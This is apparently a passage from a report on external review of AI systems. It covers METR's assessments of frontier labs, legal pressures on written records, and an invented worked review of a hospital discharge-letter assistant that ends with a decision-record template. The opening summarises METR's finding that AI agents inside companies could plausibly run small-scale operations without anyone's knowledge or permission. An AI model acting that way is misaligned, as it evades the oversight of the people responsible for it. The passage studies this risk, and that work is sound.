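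METR built a case of its own in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

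| Assessment | What came from the companies | What METR added |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, 2025 | The report, internal documents, test samples, and written and spoken answers | Earlier measurements of the models' abilities, and one staff interview |
| Automated research, 2026 | The report, its survey and other non-public material | Its own tests of Opus 4.6, and a lack of public reports of automated research |
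| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Access to internal models, and information about how staff used and supervised them | Its own tests of internal and public models, and findings from an exercise in which it probed Anthropic's defences |

METR could test the agents' abilities itself, but it had to rely much more on the companies to learn how their staff used the agents every day. Readers can therefore trust the findings about ability more than those about daily use, except perhaps at Anthropic, where METR had some first-hand experience.

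### Redaction and approval

In the 2025 review, METR assessed Anthropic's redactions as well as its arguments. It asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the public would have benefited from the removed text, and whether any of that text affected METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable on balance, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in place. Readers at least know that someone outside the company has read the text they can't see.

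However, METR published its list of assumptions without Anthropic's answers. Anthropic also had the right to review the text before publication, because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement. METR understood that the review was only to protect secrets, and Anthropic asked for no changes.

The companies controlled which of their non-public information METR could use for the Frontier Risk Report, but they had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. METR considered this a clear improvement on earlier arrangements, when it had to submit some reports for approval.

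The companies still had a good deal of influence. Any of them could have left the project before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when the findings looked bad. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, and it let companies remove other details that supported its main claims.

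METR needs good relations with these companies, and it wrote that this affected how hard it argued over redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a hospital that wanted to know which supplier was more careful would learn little from the report. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and wanted clearer disclosure rules for future assessments.

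### Records written with a court in mind

Engineers who write decision records have incentives too, because a regulator or an injured patient's lawyer can demand those records. The engineer who wrote in Record 17 that the model might contradict the medication block was helping her colleagues, but a company lawyer might prefer that she had told them in person and left no written evidence.

Anton Valukas's investigation of General Motors' ignition switch found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. A 2008 GM presentation advised staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". A reviewer who searched GM's files only for the word "defect" could have missed the problem.

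Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed the embarrassing fact that graders had received their models' reasoning, and Anthropic corrected its answer to METR. But these are the cases that became public, and nobody can count the warnings people decided not to write down. The FDA's decision to open internal audit reports to its investigators may eventually provide better evidence, if somebody compares reports from before and after the change.

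Where the law requires a design rationale or a test report, a company also breaks the law by writing nothing, and several of the FDA's warning letters concerned missing records. Writing a problem down can even protect a company that then fixes it, because the record shows that it took care. A company faces the most legal risk if it recorded a danger and did nothing about it. Still, a law that requires a company to give reasons doesn't ensure that they are frank.

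Fear of litigation can make written admissions of a problem rarer without making each one less informative. The reviewer estimated earlier that 40% of teams would admit in writing that the model's text might contradict the medication block if this were a real problem, and 4% if it were not. Suppose that fear of a lawsuit cuts these figures to 10% and 1%. The likelihood ratio is still 10.

In a company where people are afraid to write down bad news, she can infer almost nothing from its absence. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that the problem was real. Before the change, a record without the admission would have lowered her confidence to 38%. After the change, it lowers it only to 48%.

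Whistleblower protection is one remedy. SB 53 protects people who tell regulators or their employers about catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The European code of practice describes a healthy company as one that does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. The code also suggests surveying staff anonymously about whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. Anthropic, for example, told METR that it had received no reports of broken safety rules related to sabotage. Such a survey would help a reviewer interpret that statement, because a lack of reports is reassuring only if people know how to make one and aren't afraid to.

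Whistleblower laws protect people who have already decided to speak, often after something has gone badly wrong. They do less for an engineer deciding whether to add a potentially embarrassing sentence to a decision record. Limits on how others may use the record could help her more. The AI Office may use the information it collects under its new powers only for enforcing the AI Act. It can still fine the company, however, and a court elsewhere might order the company to hand over its own copy. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided that auditors follow established practices. They want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm.

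American aviation has gone further. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally does not use the reports to punish people, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it promptly. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

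A hospital could set up something similar for the discharge assistant. Doctors and pharmacists would report letters with errors, including ones they had signed, to an office that removed the names before passing the reports to the company. The reviewer could then compare those reports with the company's list of known defects.

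## A worked review of one AI system's records

The reviewer now has to give the discharge company an answer. The company, its records and the results of her checks are invented, but the published studies she compares them with are real.

The company asks her to accept four claims and offers one item from its folder in support of each.

| Claim | What the company offers | What that shows without a check |
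|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends no letter without a doctor's approval | Record 9: "We will block sending until a doctor signs" | The team decided this in January 2026 |
| The company trained on no records from the two test hospitals | Record 23: "We will keep these hospitals' records out of the training data" | The team knew that an overlap would spoil its tests |
| The released version is the tested one | The changelog, which ends with version 3.4 | Nobody has listed a change since version 3.4 |
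| Harmful omissions occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 letters | 12,000 passed tests | 12,000 letters passed a check of some kind |

For each claim she looks for the most likely way it could be false, and then for the cheapest check that would reveal it.

### The doctor's approval

Record 9 would be wrong if the system could send letters by a second route, such as an overnight job that sends overdue ones. The reviewer asks the hospitals for two lists from October, one of letters sent and one of doctors' signatures, and matches them with a single database query. She uses the hospitals' logs because a fault in the company's software might also corrupt the company's log. She then tries to send an unsigned letter.

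All 8,312 letters had a doctor's signature from before they went out, and the software blocked her unsigned one. Her verdict is **accept**.

She does not accept the signatures as evidence that doctors catch the assistant's mistakes. In the same logs, doctors signed 31% of the letters unchanged within ten seconds of opening them. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, warn that a low edit rate can mean good drafts, superficial review or automation bias (the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily).

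Ten seconds is very short. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial in which doctors wrote discharge summaries for simulated patients. Those who started from an AI draft took roughly six minutes per summary, and their edited versions were better than the raw drafts. So review can improve AI drafts when doctors spend time on it.

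Even careful readers can be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% in the least experienced group and from 82% to 46% in the most experienced group. According to *For the record*, omissions may be even harder to catch, because the doctor has to notice that something is missing.

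### The training data

The company trained its supplier's model further on letters from four hospitals, and built its tests from patients at two others. Record 23 could be wrong if somebody imported the test hospitals' records before the decision. A less obvious problem is that the same patient may have been treated at both a training hospital and a test hospital. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), which also dealt with hospital summaries, avoided this by dividing the data by patient, so that nobody appeared in both the training and test sets.

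The reviewer asks for the hospital and patient codes behind every training letter and every test, and has a program compare them. The hospitals had replaced patients' names with scrambled codes. If each hospital scrambled them differently, the program would find no overlap even with hundreds of shared patients. She therefore has the hospitals add one patient they know attended both hospitals, and confirms that the program finds that patient.

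The training data contains no letters from the test hospitals. But nine of the test patients also appear in it as patients of another hospital, so the model may have learned about their illnesses before the test.

Her verdict is **accept with a condition**. The company must drop those nine patients from its test results. It must also limit the claim to its own training, because it doesn't know what its supplier used.

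The comparison also turned up something that she had not been looking for. The 12,000 tests came from only 300 patients.

### The released version

The company reran its tests on version 3.4 in mid-September, and the changelog has no later entry. If the claim fails, the most likely cause is a change outside the company's code.

Users of an AI tool may have little control over it. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a real drafting tool at a Dutch hospital. The supplier of the hospital's record system chose and maintained the language model, and the researchers could not replace it. The researchers published a table showing how the tested system differed from the one doctors now use. For example, nobody edited the drafts in the study, but doctors must now review and edit them. The discharge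 company's folder has no such table.

The reviewer compares the hashes of the code and the model's instructions in the test report with those on a hospital's server. She also reads the model version logged with each recent letter. The two checks take her less than an hour. The code and instructions match, but the supplier's model changed on 6 October.

Her verdict is **reject**. The claim was true for about three weeks. The company can keep its tests of the medication block, which the model does not touch, but it has to rerun every test of the model's own text. It should also ask the supplier for a fixed version of the model.

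### Harmful omissions

Other studies give her reason to doubt a perfect score. Lin and colleagues had a language model summarise 25 hospital stays, and in 24 of the summaries, two clinicians agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers 356 AI-drafted clinic notes that doctors checked. Wang and Wang report that 18% of the notes had omissions and 5.3% had an error of some kind that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected.

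These figures don't translate directly into harmful omissions from discharge letters. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit that found six omissions in 50 drafts, but doctors writing by hand left out the same items 58% of the time, so most of the six were probably minor. Still, finding no harmful omissions in 12,000 letters would be remarkable, so she first suspects a problem with the tests.

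By the 3 ÷ N rule, the claim passes if the 40 rewordings of each patient's notes count as separate tests, but fails if each of the 300 patients counts as one test.

The truth could lie in between. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics to tests that share a template:

effective number of tests = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

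Here m is the number of tests in each group, 40, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. ρ is 0 if the rewordings behave like unrelated tests and 1 if they always agree. If they always agree, each group counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains.

| Correlation between rewordings (ρ) | Effective number of tests | 95% upper limit on harmful omissions | Does the claim pass? |
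|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 | Yes |
| 0.077 | About 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Only just |
| 0.7 | About 420 | 1 in 140 | No |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 | No |

So the claim fails if there is even a weak correlation. The reviewer can't estimate ρ from the final run because every test passed, but the company kept the results of an earlier run in March with 400 failures. The failures all came from 14 patients, and for each one the assistant failed 28 or 29 of the 40 rewordings. That gives a correlation of about 0.7. Kaur warns that the corrected number is an approximation, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of seven for the claim to hold.

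Her verdict is **reject**. The company would need about 3,000 letters, each for a different patient and none with a harmful omission. Lin and colleagues' software can search a summary for likely omissions in under 20 seconds for $0.03 to $0.13, so searching 3,000 letters would cost at most $390. Clinicians would then have to judge what it flagged, which would cost far more. The researchers did not measure how many omissions the software misses, so a search that flagged nothing would not show that the letters had no harmful omissions.

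### An assumption that no test covered

While reading the other decision records, the reviewer comes across Record 31:

> *Decision:* The model will read the clinical notes but not the laboratory system.
>
> *Consequences:* Drafting will be faster. We assume doctors write important results in the notes.

This design is realistic. The tool Mehri and colleagues tested also received laboratory results only when somebody had mentioned them in the notes.

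Like the system, the company had worked from the notes when it wrote the correct letter for each test. If nobody had recorded a result in the notes, it was missing from both the draft and the correct letter, and the test passed. More tests of this kind would not have caught the omission. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) describes a related problem in which the available notes may not support all the clinical inferences and plans in a discharge summary.

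The reviewer picks 200 recent discharges at random and asks a hospital doctor to search the laboratory system for seriously abnormal results that no note mentions. The doctor finds four. The draft letters had omitted all of them, and the signing doctor had added the result in only one case. One of the other three patients went home with high potassium, on a medicine that raises it, and nobody told the family doctor.

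Three harmful omissions in 200 letters is a rate of 1.5%. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, she would have had about a 0.1% chance of finding three or more. The fourth claim is therefore almost certainly false.

Record 31 led her to the most serious fault in the product because an engineer had written down an assumption that the team could easily have left unstated. The record was not, however, evidence that the letters were complete.

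### A decision record form for assurance

The reviewer was lucky to notice one sentence in 40 records. A better form would have linked Record 31 to the claim about omissions and included a field for how to check the assumption.

Published templates already contain some of what she needs. *Markdown Any Decision Records* (MADR) has fields for the decision-makers, the experts they consulted and the options they considered, plus an optional field for how somebody will check that the team followed the decision. *A Definition of Done for Architectural Decision Making* (ZIO, 2020) defines a decision as finished only once the team has scheduled the work, a check that it was carried out, and a date to reconsider the decision.

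The form below adds what a safety reviewer needs. It is filled in for Record 17, with roles in place of people's names.

| Field | Entry for Record 17 |
|---|---|
| Title and status | Medication list from the prescribing system. Accepted 3 March 2026. Amended 22 May 2026 by Record 34, which refreshes the block when the doctor signs |
| Context | In trial drafts the language model sometimes dropped a medicine or changed a dose. The prescribing system holds the list that the ward doctor approved |
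| Decision | Copy the list into a fixed block of the letter. The model writes the rest and does not edit the block |
| Consequences | Mistakes in the prescribing system will reach the letter. The model's own text may contradict the block |
| **Hazard and claim affected** | Hazard: the family doctor prescribes a wrong dose from the letter. Claim: the doses in the block match the prescribing system when the doctor signs |
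| **Options rejected, and dissent** | A second model checks a list written by the first. Rejected after a month's trial, because it missed wrong insulin doses. The ward pharmacist wanted to ban doses from the model's own text as well, and still does |
| **Exact artefact version** | Release 3.4, with its hash; the function that builds the medication block |
| **Check that the decision was carried out** | Draft and sign letters for 200 test patients, changing a dose after the draft for 50 of them, and compare the blocks with the prescribing system. Last run 18 November 2026: all 200 matched |
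| **Events that make this record invalid** | A later step passes the block through a model; a hospital lets other staff amend the approved list; a hospital replaces its prescribing system |
| **Author and reviewer** | Author: lead engineer. Reviewer: clinical safety officer, who did not work on the design |
| Later additions | Fields in bold added 20 November 2026. The rejected option and the dissent come from meeting notes of 2 March |

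The last row matters because the company is filling in the new fields eight months after the decision. If it left out the date, a reader would assume the team had thought of all this in March.

The pharmacist's dissent is probably the most useful entry because it gives the reviewer someone to talk to and something specific to look for, doses in the model's own text. If nobody disagreed, the author should say so and name the people who were asked.

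To identify the artefact, the author should name a function instead of a line number. TYPO3's *Architecture Decision Records*, the rules of a working software project, bans line numbers because an edit higher up in the file can make them wrong. In one case, a line number that had pointed to relevant code later pointed to a closing bracket. The project also requires every count to appear beside the command that produces it, so that readers can repeat the count.

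The check should use whatever evidence would expose a failure, which is often something other than the code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare 1,317 recorded decisions with the projects' code. The models' labels suggest that about a quarter of the decisions could not be checked from code alone. Decisions about how the software is installed and run made up 42% of the cases the models misjudged, more than any other kind. Record 9 is partly a decision of this kind, so the reviewer needed the hospitals' logs.

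A list of invalidating events catches problems that a review date would miss. If the company had planned to reconsider its test results in January, it would have relied on them for three months after the supplier changed the model. A review date is still useful, because nobody will think of every event. Wang and Wang suggest that hospitals also record who has the authority to stop using a system, and the discharge company could add this to its records on the most serious hazards.

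### What each status should mean

"Accepted" was the right status for Record 17 in March. After the team decided in May to refresh the block at signing, a reader who saw only "accepted" would have missed part of the design. TYPO3 handles this with a strict set of rules, and UK Ministry of Justice records have one more status, "rejected".

| Status | What a reviewer may assume | What the team must add |
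|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Nothing has been decided, so no claim may rest on it | The evidence and a recommendation |
| Accepted | The decision and the facts behind it still hold | The date |
| Amended | Most of it holds | Which part does not, the date and the newer record |
| Superseded | It no longer holds | The date and whatever replaced it |
| Deprecated | The team is removing the feature and has no replacement | When the removal will be complete |
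| Rejected | The team considered this and turned it down | The reasons |

At TYPO3, whoever writes the newer record must update the older one in the same change, and an automatic test fails if only one of the two links to the other. If a record still has a plain "accepted" status after one of its premises has expired, the project treats this as a defect to fix. The reasoning in the old record stays unchanged.

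*Documenting architecture decisions*, in the British Government Digital Service's GDS Way, is less strict and allows teams to edit an accepted record to clarify it or add consequences. If nobody has started to carry out the decision and the reviewers agree, teams may also replace it. Once work has begun, they must write a new record. This is sensible for colleagues, who can look up the earlier text in version control. An outside reviewer who receives only a folder of documents can't, so she should ask for the edit history too.

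The Service also lets teams leave out the word "accepted", because any record in the main branch of the repository counts as accepted. That information disappears when somebody exports the file. For assurance, each record should include its status.

An accepted decision may still be unfinished, so the Service tells teams to track the remaining work and discuss it at regular meetings. A reviewer can see the date and result of the last check on the form above.

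### Which decisions deserve the long form

Suppose the long form takes three hours to write, check and review. Forty of them would take 120 hours, about three weeks of one engineer's time, and the checks would need repeating. In the student experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, participants thought the more detailed template left less room for ambiguity but took more effort. Some preferred the short one for daily work and would save the long one for large projects or higher-stakes work.

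The company can do the same. It should use the long form when a wrong decision, or one that nobody carried out, would make a claim in the safety case false. Records 9, 17, 23 and 31 all qualify. For other decisions, such as a choice between two code formatters, Nygard's page or two is enough. The same rule would cover some choices that the team never recorded, such as how many days of notes the model reads.

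Software can fill in part of the form. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* describes logs that capture data versions, training settings and test results as the work happens, in a form that reveals tampering. The company could copy the exact version and the latest test result from such a log, but not the pharmacist's objection. The logs for a large project can run to terabytes, and someone with the right expertise has to read them. They may also contain trade secrets, and setting them up can slow development.

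Teams are more likely to keep up their records if they share the work. The survey of GitHub projects cited in *Context Matters* found that lasting record-keeping efforts were usually collaborative and did not depend on one architect. At the discharge company, the engineer could record the decision, the pharmacist could describe the hazard, and a tester could add the result of the check.

Filling in decision records becomes a ritual when people do it because someone will count them. *How to create Architectural Decision Records (ADRs)* (2023) describes two kinds of poor record that result. In a "Fairy Tale", the writer gives a shallow reason and no drawbacks, such as choosing a load balancer because it balances load. In a "Sales Pitch", the writer exaggerates. ZIO adds that a team with only one real option should explain that instead of inventing others to satisfy the template.

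The extra fields can also be filled in without thought. An author can write "none" under dissent every time, or choose a check that could never fail. A language model can now complete all the fields in seconds, which saves time, but the engineer loses a chance to notice that nobody has tested an assumption. An automatic test can confirm that every field has an entry, but not that anyone thought about it.

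The company can reduce the risk by keeping long forms few and removing any field that has not helped anyone in a year. The reviewer can pick one form at random and ask the team to run its check while she watches. If nobody remembers how, she should give the recorded result little weight.
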